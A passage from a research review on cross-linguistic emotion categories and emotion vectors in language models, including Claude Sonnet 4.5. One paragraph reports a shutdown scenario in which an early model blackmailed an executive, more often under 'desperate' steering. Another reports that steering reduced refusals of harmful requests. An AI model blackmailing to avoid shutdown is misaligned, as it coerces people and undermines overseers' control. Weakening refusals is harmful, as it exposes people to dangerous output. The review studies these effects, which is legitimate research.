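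The other, more basic problem is that counting *ænduh* as one word for two concepts assumes that grief and regret are separate concepts in Persian. When a language has one word for everything from green to blue, it seems simpler to say it has one broad colour concept than two concepts with the same name. *Ænduh* may likewise have a single meaning that English splits. As Majid says, this would mean more variation between languages, not less, but it would also make the networks harder to compare, because their points would no longer stand for the same things.

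Jackson and colleagues used colour words to check their method. If poor word lists were causing the low agreement, colour words should also have scored low. They scored 0.35, compared with 0.09 for emotion words, and the researchers concluded that emotion words vary much more.

This conclusion has not held up well. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, repeated the comparison with 62 emotion concepts and 21 colour concepts. Forkel and List had also worked on the original study. The average index was 0.16 for emotion and 0.14 for colour, which was not a significant difference. Body parts scored 0.30, so the method can still detect when a vocabulary varies less than others. Tjuka and colleagues suggest that the added concepts brought more variation into the colour networks. The scores thus depend heavily on which concepts researchers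 include, and the finding that emotion words vary a lot is better supported than the finding that they vary more than colour words.

The role of valence has more support. Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021) concluded in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning* that words linked by colexification carry similar emotional meanings. In *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) found that the concepts with the most important connections to other emotions were "good", "want", "bad" and "love". Of these, "good" and "bad" are plain judgements of whether something is pleasant.

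### Evidence between the two positions

Russell's 1991 review, *Culture and the Categorization of Emotions*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion from ethnographies, studies of facial expressions and people's judgements of how similar emotions are. Category boundaries often differed between languages, but pleasantness and arousal recurred. Russell suggested that an emotion concept is a script, a typical sequence of causes, feelings and actions, with some steps common to all cultures and others local. On this account, *song* and "anger" could share the urge to confront someone but differ in what triggers it.

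The GRID studies of Johnny Fontaine, Klaus Scherer and their colleagues made this kind of comparison systematic. They asked people how likely each of 144 features, such as a faster heartbeat or an urge to withdraw, would be if a speaker of their language used a given emotion word. In their first study, from 2007, 24 emotion words in English, French and Dutch varied along four dimensions: valence, power or control, arousal, and unpredictability. Later work extended the method to more than twenty languages. Power accounted for more of the variation than arousal in the 2007 study, whereas dominance, its nearest equivalent in Jackson and colleagues' analysis, contributed little. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so they would be hard to distinguish by valence and arousal alone, but they differ clearly in power.

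By contrast, a large experiment with videos found that specific emotion categories matched better between English and Japanese than the broad dimensions of valence and arousal did. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed 2,185 short clips to people who answered in one of the two languages. Some participants chose from 34 named emotions, and others rated valence and arousal. The researchers correlated the answers across the two languages, correcting for disagreement within each. The correlation was above 0.9 for some named emotions, but 0.74 for valence and −0.065 for arousal.

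This is compatible with the shared-word results because the two studies measure different things, and people can agree about clear cases even when their words have different boundaries. A Persian speaker who watches a funeral may choose *ænduh* as reliably as an English speaker chooses "grief", even though *ænduh* also covers regret. The 34 emotions were also English categories that bilingual researchers translated into Japanese, so the experiment could not reveal a Japanese category that English lacks. Only 61 people answered in Japanese, and the correlation for arousal was so close to zero that the two groups may have understood the question differently.

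Valence seems to vary less across languages than arousal does. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares English, Polish and French word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which words appear. Valence was largely shared between the three languages, while arousal and dominance differed more, even though the languages are all European.

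How similar word meanings appear across languages also depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied about a thousand everyday concepts in 53 languages, describing each word by its closeness to a set of reference words. When the reference words stood for 13 basic dimensions, such as colour, touch and emotion, the average similarity between languages was 0.63 (a transformed correlation). With other sets of reference words and the same underlying data, it was between 0.33 and 0.42. According to the 1992 review *Cultural variations in emotion*, whether researchers find differences or similarities in emotions likewise depends to an important degree on the level at which they describe them.

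### Does a missing word mean a missing feeling?

An obvious objection to the evidence from vocabulary is that people can have a feeling without having a word for it. Majid writes that among the Baining of Papua New Guinea, hosts feel *awumbuk* when overnight guests leave, a listlessness that can last three days. English has no word for this, but English speakers understand the description at once and may well recognise the feeling. Similarly, English speakers use "funny" for both jokes and oddities but can tell the two apart.

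Some experimental evidence supports the objection. Disa Sauter, Olivier Le Guen and Daniel Haun (2011) tested speakers of Yucatec Maya, which does not have separate words for anger and disgust. The speakers still perceived a boundary between the two expressions when shown faces that blended them in different proportions, as German speakers did. Majid cites this study alongside others that found an influence of language, including one by Cameron Doyle and Kristen Lindquist (2018) in which emotion words affected how people remembered faces. So words do not seem necessary for telling emotions apart, though they can influence how people perceive and remember them.

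If we can't infer from a missing word that people lack the feeling, we also can't infer from an existing word that it names a distinct feeling. Parkinson asks whether "Schadenfreude" refers to a special state or just to ordinary pleasure when a disliked person suffers, and finds no obvious way to tell. The same doubt applies to many English words on any researcher's list of emotions. Someone who dismisses *song* as mere vocabulary therefore needs a reason besides the existence of the word "anger" to treat anger as a natural category.

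Words can also affect what people do about a feeling. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, has several words for anger at strangers or equals and several others for a senior's anger at a disobedient junior. One speaker cited by Parkinson reported being less likely to hold back from striking out when feeling the first kind of anger than the second. Levy's Tahitians may have felt the same heaviness after a loss that an English speaker would call sadness, but a person who takes it for an illness will probably look for a different remedy and get a different response from neighbours.

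The objection is weaker for language models than for people, because a feeling that speakers have but rarely put into words leaves little trace in the training data. A missing word probably makes a distinction harder for a model to learn, but not impossible. For example, Persian writers presumably describe mourning and remorse in different situations, even where they use *ænduh* for both, and a model could learn the distinction from those situations.

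### A test for English emotion labels

Researchers can ask of any study based on English emotion words whether its emotion categories carry over to other languages, or only broad dimensions such as valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). Guilt and shame make a good test because both are unpleasant. Suppose researchers compute directions for the two emotions from English text and again from Hindi text, using the nearest Hindi words. If the categories carry over, the Hindi guilt direction should be clearly closer to English guilt than to English shame, and steering with it should produce guilt in particular. If only the broad dimensions carry over, the Hindi guilt direction should be about equally close to both, and steering with it should make the text more unpleasant but not specifically guilty. Comparing only joy with sadness could not distinguish these outcomes, because valence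 alone separates those two emotions.

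## The emotion vectors found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues computed a vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 English emotion words, using only English text. The words include "guilty" and "ashamed", the pair suggested above as a test of whether emotion categories carry over to other languages, but that test still needs vectors computed from text in other languages. The results show how the English vectors are arranged and how the assistant's replies depend on them.

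### From words to vectors

The researchers gave Claude 100 topics, such as a student who is refused a scholarship or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude wrote 12 stories on every topic for each emotion, about 205,000 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one story for "nervous", a player with sweaty palms has paced outside the coach's office long enough to memorise every trophy in the display case.

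The researchers fed the stories back into Claude and recorded its activations. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, because the emotion should be apparent by that point. They then averaged over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean over all the emotions, as described in the first section.

The last step removes patterns that have nothing to do with emotion. The researchers generated dialogues without any emotional content, such as factual questions and answers, and found the main directions along which the activations for these dialogues varied. They kept enough directions to cover 50% of the variance. If v_e is the vector for emotion e, and p₁, p₂ and so on are these directions, each of length 1, then

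v_e ← v_e − Σ (v_e · p_k) p_k

For example, if an emotion vector is (3, 4) and neutral text varies along (0, 1), removing the part along (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). The main findings also held without this step. Most of them come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Two tests suggest that the vectors represent more than the vocabulary of the stories. When Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector while Claude was completing the phrase "He feels", the matching emotion word became more likely. In the other test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the number in the message. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

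### How the vectors are arranged

The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the 171 vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones.

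An earlier study had collected human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of the words. The first component correlated 0.81 with the valence ratings, and the second correlated 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

The two components together account for 41% of the variance. The other 59% is probably partly noise, but it must also contain whatever separates emotions that are equally unpleasant and equally intense. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "guilty" and "ashamed" fell into the same one, along with 30 other words including "lonely", "jealous" and "nostalgic". Ten clusters are coarse for 171 words, so sharing one does not mean that Claude confuses guilt with shame. But the comparison with human ratings did not test the part of the geometry that separates the two.

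### How the assistant's replies draw on the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the vectors at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, after the model has processed the user's message but before it generates a reply. They used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply. In all eight, the "loving" vector was more active at this marker than at the end of the user's message, even when the user had complained that the last answer was useless.

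The researchers then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The values at the opening marker correlated 0.87 with the average values over the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. This suggests that much of a reply's emotional tone is set before its first word, although eight prompts are a small sample.

The model uses these vectors for other speakers as well as the assistant. The researchers computed new vectors from dialogues between a human and an AI, and relabelling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" hardly changed them. The model did represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. The assistant persona thus seems to consist partly in which of these general-purpose vectors become active during the assistant's turn.

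Post-training changed that selection, raising the values for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowering those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral prompts correlated 0.90 with those on emotionally difficult prompts, so the shift was fairly uniform, at least in English. Measuring the existing vectors on translated prompts, in both the base and post-trained models, would be an easy way to test whether the shift is as strong in other languages.

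The assistant's reactions to a user's emotions may vary more between cultures than the emotions themselves do. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" most resembled the vectors for being sorry, guilty and docile, and steering with it made Claude apologise. Apologising to an angry customer is normal in English, but in Malagasy, where speakers use different words for a senior's anger and a stranger's, the appropriate response might depend on who is angry.

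The vectors also affect Claude's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered Claude with one of 35 emotion vectors at a time while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase and about 15% after the "hostile" decrease.

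However, the steering was strong, with an added vector half as long as a typical activation. At that strength, when the researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, the "blissful" vector made it write about brightening someone's day instead of fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from Claude misreading the activity.

Valence could explain much of the effect on preferences, since the more pleasant an emotion, the more closely its vector tracked what Claude preferred (a correlation of 0.76). But the effect on blackmail depends on something more specific than whether the emotion is pleasant. In one test, an assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be shut down, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Mild steering with the "desperate" vector raised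 this to 72%, and the "calm" vector reduced it to 0%. Steering with either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, though only one of these emotions is pleasant.

This matters for Sofroniew and colleagues' proposal to monitor deployed models for signs of desperation. A monitor that tracked only valence in Hindi conversations would not distinguish sadness from desperation, which had opposite effects in this test.

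### Where English enters

English enters the study at five points:

| Step | English material | What another language might change |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 171 emotion words | The boundaries between emotions |
| Stories | Prompt, topics and text | The situations and signs that express an emotion |
| Neutral dialogues | Prompt and text | The patterns removed as irrelevant |
| Tests | Users' messages and activities | The reply that seems fitting |
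| Human ratings | Ratings of 45 words | How pleasant or intense an emotion seems |

The emotion word in the prompt still determines what Claude writes about, even though Claude is banned from using it in the stories. Many of the topics come from American life, such as high school reunions, college application essays and an apartment building "going condo". Claude is also prompted to describe bodily sensations, which suits the Americans who defined anger by their blood pressure better than the Ifaluk speakers who defined emotions by situations. But it is prompted to describe situations too, so the procedure could be adapted.

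The word list also affects the vectors because the researchers subtract the average across all the words from each one. The three clusters they labelled fear, despair and hostility contain 98 of the 171 words, so the average leans towards unpleasant emotions. A list with a different balance would shift every vector by the same amount, which would change the cosines between emotions even if Claude represented each emotion in the same way.

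The paper and its appendix describe no experiment in a language other than English. The Chinese character 震 ("shake") is among the five tokens that the "surprised" vector promotes most. This fits the evidence that concepts share features across languages, but it is a single character. The researchers also mention work by Wu and colleagues, whose emotion features predicted human ratings of words in several languages. They ran their own vectors over large document collections, some of which include text in other languages, but did not break down the results by language.

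### Replications in open models

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used the same English words and nearly the same prompt, but only nine stories per emotion. Each model wrote a set of stories, and each model then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer:

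| Model studied | Author of the stories | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence was nearly as strong as in Claude, whichever model wrote the stories. Arousal was about twice as strong with Gemma's stories, even when Apertus processed them, so the difference does not arise from each model handling its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily cues, but they have not checked this.

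A change of author halved the correlation with arousal, even though the words and the prompt stayed the same. The same problem could affect comparisons between languages. If researchers found weaker arousal with Hindi stories than with English ones, the cause could be the language, but it could equally be that the model writes flatter stories in Hindi. To tell these apart, they would need at least two sets of stories in each language, by different authors, to see how much the result varies within one language.

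The correlation between the first component and valence also depends on the layer. When Gemma-4-E4B read its own stories, the correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. It was 0.10 at layer 28, which is two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for Claude. If the researchers had looked only at that depth, they would have concluded that Gemma's first component has almost nothing to do with valence. But the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed similar from layer to layer, so the information about valence had probably moved to other components. If the first component didn't correlate with valence in another language, that would be similarly weak evidence that the model didn't represent valence in that language.

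Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found that arousal is harder to recover than valence. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, they computed emotion vectors for Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models from human-written texts labelled with 27 emotions. They asked each model to rate the emotion labels for valence and arousal, then looked for the combination of components that best matched the ratings. In Llama, the first component alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal. Combining components raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.87.

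A combination of several components can easily overfit only 27 labels. A more demanding test used people's ratings of 44,728 English words, where the correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which a single word does not provide. The arousal direction is still more useful than one would expect from a correlation of 0.23, because steering along it made the models' writing more intense without making it more pleasant or unpleasant.

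Steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. In Llama, raising arousal reduced refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the words that begin an answer. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", are lower in valence and arousal than words typical of compliance, such as "Here" and "Yes". When they prevented the model from updating its scores for 21 such tokens as it wrote, refusals fell to 26.0% without any steering. Doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect.

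If this explanation is right, the link between arousal and refusal depends partly on particular English words. A refusal in Hindi or Swahili begins with other words, which may lie elsewhere in the space. The same change in arousal could then affect refusals differently, even if the model represented arousal identically in all three languages.

### Why valence is weak evidence for universal categories

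Sofroniew and colleagues do not argue that the match between Claude's emotion vectors and human psychology shows that the model's 171 emotion concepts hold for people in general. They were not surprised to find valence and arousal, and expected that a simple embedding model might show similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) supports this expectation. It applied the story procedure to static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion of a story, even on new topics and without the emotion word. For example, one of the stories for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. Words for such events often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Directions computed from the stories were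 more accurate than the vectors for the emotion words by 0.06 to 0.28, but the word vectors alone reproduced most of the result.

Word associations cannot easily explain the Tylenol test, where only a number changed, and they do not explain the effects of steering on blackmail. Claude's vectors therefore probably contain more information than static word vectors. But the evidence for this comes from those tests, and valence is the part of the geometry that simple word statistics could produce. Valence is also the part that human languages share most, so we should expect to find it in Hindi whether or not Hindi speakers divide up unpleasant emotions as English speakers do.

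A toy example makes the problem concrete. Suppose emotion vectors had two numbers, the first for valence and the second for the difference between guilt and shame:

| | Joy | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate words | (4, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| One word for guilt and shame | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) |

In the first row, the squared values add up to 24 for valence and 2 for the other dimension, so the first component is valence and accounts for 24/26, or 92%, of the variance. In the second row, the language has only two emotion words, and subtracting their average leaves joy at 3 and the merged emotion at −3. The first component is still valence and matches the ratings perfectly, but the distinction between guilt and shame has disappeared.

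Researchers cannot use the extraction method to choose between emotion vocabularies either, because it produces a vector for any word that a model can write stories about. Wierzbicka points out that "anger" is an English concept just as *song* is an Ifaluk one, and a researcher who started with *song* would get a *song* vector. Researchers could choose between vocabularies by making the comparison proposed in the first section and also checking which vectors predict and steer the model's writing more accurately in each language. Ifaluk probably has too little text for this, but Hindi or Persian would work.

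## Emotion features compared in English, Chinese and other languages

Claude's 171 emotion vectors came only from English text. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for emotion features in English and Chinese in two open models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. In Gemma, about 70% of the features they found for one language also appeared in the other, and these shared features predicted how pleasant people find words in either language. Three later studies used other methods and also found similarities between languages. But all four studies each used the same list of emotions for every language, so none could discover an emotion missing from its list.

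### From word associations to features

Wu and colleagues took 26 emotion categories from earlier psychological research, such as awe, boredom and nostalgia, and gave each one an English and a Chinese label. For each label, they collected associated words from Small World of Words, a project in which participants see a word and reply with three others. This gave an average of 290 English and 241 Chinese words per emotion. The Chinese associations came from a separate Chinese dataset, so only the labels depended on translation.

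Next, they ran the words through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features each word activated. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose features most resembled those of the emotion's label, and pooled all the features these words activated. They then combined the pools for all 26 emotions into an "emotion space" for each language. At layer 9 of Gemma, the English space had 8,249 features and the Chinese space had 7,947.

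The two spaces have 5,662 features in common. But the autoencoder has only 16,384 features in total, so each emotion space contains about half of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share

8,249 × 7,947 / 16,384 ≈ 4,001

features, and the real overlap is only about 1.4 times as large.

The sets for single emotions are more informative. An emotion had on average 1,277 features in English and 1,353 in Chinese, with 485 shared, compared with about 105 expected by chance. But each feature in the English space belongs to about four of the 26 emotions on average (26 × 1,277 / 8,249), so many of the 485 could be general features that are active for almost any word, or for any unpleasant one. Wu and colleagues do not report whether English anger shares more features with Chinese anger than with Chinese fear, which would help test this.

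The overlap also depends on where in the model one looks. The last column divides the shared features by the features found in either language, using the averages that Wu and colleagues report:

| Model and layer | English features per emotion | Chinese features per emotion | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 1,277 | 1,353 | 485 | 0.23 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 1,269 | 1,135 | 695 | 0.41 |
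| Gemma, layer 31 | 246 | 119 | 37 | 0.11 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 2,518 | 2,976 | 1,111 | 0.25 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 1,185 | 1,843 | 457 | 0.18 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 428 | 572 | 113 | 0.13 |

In Gemma, the overlap is highest in the middle of the model, as it was for translated paragraphs in Claude. In Llama, it falls steadily from the earliest of the three layers to the last. Using an autoencoder with a larger dictionary of features lowers the overlap at Gemma's layer 9 from 0.23 to 0.12, perhaps because the larger dictionary splits broad features into narrower ones that are more often specific to one language. All these figures may understate the overlap in ordinary text, since models seem to share fewer features on single words than on longer passages.

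### Predicting human ratings and steering

To test whether the features match human judgements, Wu and colleagues used existing valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They trained decision-tree models to predict a word's ratings from the features it activated, using three sets of features: the whole dictionary, the features shared by the two emotion spaces, and the features in neither space.

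The shared features did about as well as the whole dictionary and better than the features in neither space. They also allowed a model trained on English ratings to predict Chinese ones, and vice versa, though less accurately than a model trained on the same language. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. The paper plots these correlations without giving numerical values, so the size of the gaps is hard to state.

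The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the shared features. The features in neither space were inactive for all of the emotion words (up to 520) used to build the spaces. Some of these features may represent things like computer code and be inactive for most single words, so they could hardly predict ratings of any kind. Features shared by English and Chinese words for something else, such as tools, would be a fairer control.

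Wu and colleagues did not separately test the features that appeared in only one language's emotion space (2,587 for English and 2,285 for Chinese), which are the most likely to reflect a difference between the languages. These features probably add little on valence and arousal, because the shared features already did about as well as the whole dictionary. But valence and arousal ratings are a poor test of finer distinctions between emotions.

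To steer the models, the researchers kept a subset of each emotion's features (45 of 986 for English "fear") and added their directions to the models' activations. The models then wrote a sentence for each of 400 neutral English words, and a classifier judged which emotion each sentence expressed. The score for the intended emotion rose steadily in both models as the steering got stronger.

The paper gives three examples of steering in Chinese, and its captions are inconsistent about what they test. One caption calls the vectors English, which would make this steering across languages, while another calls them specific to each language. In one example, where the model answers as an elderly scientist receiving a Nobel Prize, steering towards "confusion" turned a joyful answer into one about loneliness and pain that nobody understands. The answer became unpleasant, but it sounds more like sadness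 than confusion. We would expect this if valence carried over and the specific category did not, though one example is very weak evidence.

### Valence directions in more languages

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) studied valence in 11 languages, including Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. Each language's valence direction was the average activation for pleasant words minus the average for unpleasant ones. These directions each had a cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more with a direction pooled from all the languages.

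The pooled direction includes the language it is compared with, which raises the cosine. If 11 directions of equal length all had a cosine of 0.87 with one another, each would have a cosine of 0.94 with their average. Even 0.87 would be a close match. But the word lists for the other languages are translations of an English list, so the method could not pick up pleasant or unpleasant words that the English list lacks.

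Although the directions were so similar, the English vector steered most low-resource languages less well than the pooled vector. Laurent and colleagues attribute this partly to the vectors' lengths, which cosine similarity ignores. The English vector was too large relative to the activations of low-resource languages, and adding it could make the output break down. Pooling produced a shorter vector that avoided the problem.

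*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and reported much lower agreement, with 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and only 0.16 between English and French. Radwan and colleagues wrote one short story for each of nine emotions, averaged the activations over 50 paraphrases of each story, and took the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence direction. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the first component does not track valence at every layer. Radwan and colleagues also used the next-to-last layer, where we expect activations to depend more on the output language. The low figures could therefore come from the method, even if the model represents valence similarly in all three languages.

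Comparing predictions avoids some of these problems. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026), Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues computed valence directions in a multilingual model that represents whole sentences. A direction computed from English Facebook posts predicted people's ratings of English and Danish literature almost as well as one computed from the literature itself, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.66. However, English and Danish are closely related, and the researchers did not test more distant languages.

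### Emotion categories in human-written text

Valence alone cannot separate anger from fear, so Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for a subspace, a set of directions that together capture most of the variation between emotions. They extracted it from synthetic text that paired neutral sentences with versions expressing different emotions. Judging by the emotions at each end, the first direction resembled valence, the second control, the third approach or avoidance, and the fourth arousal.

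They then tested the subspace on eight datasets of human-written text with emotion labels. These included Hindi short stories, Spanish tweets, Italian comments on YouTube and Facebook, French texts for children, and German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries. (The paper counts five languages, but with English there are six.) For each emotion, they computed the cosine between its average activation in a dataset and its average in the synthetic text. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the emotion from activations within the subspace:

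| Model | Cosine, English | Cosine, other languages | Probe accuracy, English | Probe accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, base | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, post-trained | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 2, post-trained | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The other languages match the synthetic text about as well as English does. But each cosine is for a single emotion compared with itself, and two different emotions could also have a high cosine. Suppose the average activation is (10, 1) for anger and (10, −1) for fear, where the first number is common to all text and only the second distinguishes the emotions. Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though their second numbers are opposite. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers removed the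 common part before computing the cosines.

The probes are better evidence because they must distinguish between the emotions. Guessing among the study's nine emotions would give an accuracy of 0.11. On a set of English and Spanish tweets, four of the five models scored 0.11 in both languages, while the base version of Llama scored 0.55 in English and 0.50 in Spanish. Because the four models failed in both languages, the cause is probably something other than language, such as mismatched labels.

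The type of text seems to matter at least as much as the language. Reichman and colleagues also measured how much the distances between activations stretched or shrank relative to the synthetic text. In the post-trained Llama, 71% of layers were highly distorted for both the English Reddit comments and the German plays. For the Hindi stories, the average stretch was 1.02, where 1 means no change.

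Reichman and colleagues also trained a small network for each emotion to shift the models' activations so that they would name that emotion when asked about a text. This raised the rate at which Llama named the target emotion from 9% to 83% for English and from 8% to 84% for the other languages. Hindi reached only 67% in Llama and 46% in Ministral, but English Reddit comments also reached only 67% in Llama. Since each network learned to make the model output one particular label, these results are stronger evidence that researchers can control the label than that the models represent the emotion in the same way in all the languages.

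### Emotion neurons in four languages

Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, studied the 768 neurons (single entries in an activation) in one layer of XLM-R, an older model that reads text in 100 languages but does not write replies. They used a version trained on English sentences labeled as neutral, joy, love, anger, fear or sadness. They then recorded its activations on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences with the same labels.

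Researchers averaged each neuron's activation for each emotion in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian, then compared the averages between languages. The correlation was 0.94 for Dutch and Slovenian, 0.90 for Dutch and Japanese, 0.84 for Arabic and Slovenian, and 0.77 for Arabic and Dutch. But they classified only about 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons as shared by all four languages, and 35% as specific to one. Most of the rest were only weakly active.

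These results are compatible because the classification uses a strict cutoff. A neuron counts as shared for an emotion only if its average activation is above 0.5 in all four languages. A neuron with averages of 0.55, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.49 would not count as shared, even though its activation is almost the same in each language. The percentages would change with the cutoff, so the correlations are more reliable.

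Shared neurons were more common for fear and joy than for love. Singh and colleagues connect this with the idea that basic emotions vary less between cultures than social ones. Slovenian had only 13 neurons of its own, compared with 98 for Japanese and 111 for Arabic. The researchers suggest that Slovenian relies more on the shared neurons because it is more similar to English.

The model's errors could explain part of this pattern. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases of an emotion it finds with how often its labels are correct, was 0.346 for Arabic, compared with 0.420 for Japanese and 0.439 for Slovenian. If the model misunderstands many Arabic sentences, their average activations will look different even if it represents anger the same way. But Japanese and Slovenian had similar scores and very different numbers of language-specific neurons, so errors probably don't explain all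 of it. Singh and colleagues did not switch any neurons off, so we do not know which ones the model relies on to identify an emotion.

The choice of languages can affect which neurons researchers identify as shared across languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which studied models that process speech, found that low-resource languages provided evidence about shared emotion neurons that the other languages did not.

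### Function vectors represent the task

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest similarities. A function vector represents a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Each prompt in this study contained five sentences labelled with emotions, then a new sentence to label. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The researchers recorded the outputs of a few heads at the end of many such prompts, averaged each head's output across the prompts, and summed the averages to get the function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can partly replace the examples.

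Function vectors were computed separately from examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The cosine similarities between the vectors for different languages were 0.94–0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85–0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The vectors also worked across languages. In one test, the prompt listed colours and countries as well as emotions and did not explain the task. Qwen sometimes answered "yellow" to a sentence about fear, and its F1 score for English sentences was 0.6 out of 100. Adding the English function vector raised the score to 48.6, and the Spanish one raised it to 50.2.

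The function vector makes the model answer with an emotion but does not determine which one. The researchers add the same vector to every sentence, whether it expresses anger or joy, so differences between the answers must come from how the model processes each sentence. Two languages could therefore have almost identical function vectors even if the model represented anger quite differently in each.

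The prompts could also account for part of the similarity. In the German prompts that Xue and colleagues print, only the sentence to be labelled is in German. The instructions, the list of emotions and the word "Answer" just before the model's reply are in English. If the prompts with examples follow the same pattern, each vector comes from a point just after English text and just before an English label. A useful control would be to translate the whole prompt and compare the result with a function vector for another labelling task.

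Another of their results suggests that the examples do more than show the model what the task is. Without any function vector, Qwen scored 64.1 on German sentences after five German examples, but only 45.3 after five Chinese ones. The German examples may have helped it recognise how German speakers express emotions, or just how the annotators of the German dataset used the labels.

### What translated labels can hide

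The four studies compare different things, but they all use the same emotion categories for every language:

| Study | What it compares | Emotion categories | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sets of features | 26 English categories with Chinese labels | Single words from word associations |
| Reichman and colleagues | Average activations | Nine common categories | Human-written text in six languages |
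| Singh and colleagues | Neurons | Six labels learned from English | Sentences in four languages |
| Xue and colleagues | Vectors for a labelling task | English label words | Sentences in five languages |

Translated labels can make languages look less similar than they are. In Wu and colleagues' list, the Chinese label for "entrapment" is 陷阱 ("trap"), which people probably associate more with hunting and fraud than with feeling trapped. The label for "disgust" is 厌烦, which is closer to being fed up, and the label for "awe" is 敬重, or deep respect. If the Chinese and English features for these emotions differ, the translation may be the reason.

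Using the same emotion categories for every language can also make languages look more similar than they are. Suppose a model represents texts about loss as (1, 0) and texts about danger as (0, 1), in both English and a second language. English has separate words for sadness and fear, but the second language has one word for both. If annotators sort the second language's texts into sadness and fear, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match English exactly. If they instead label the same texts with the language's own category, and half are about loss and half about danger, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with either English emotion.

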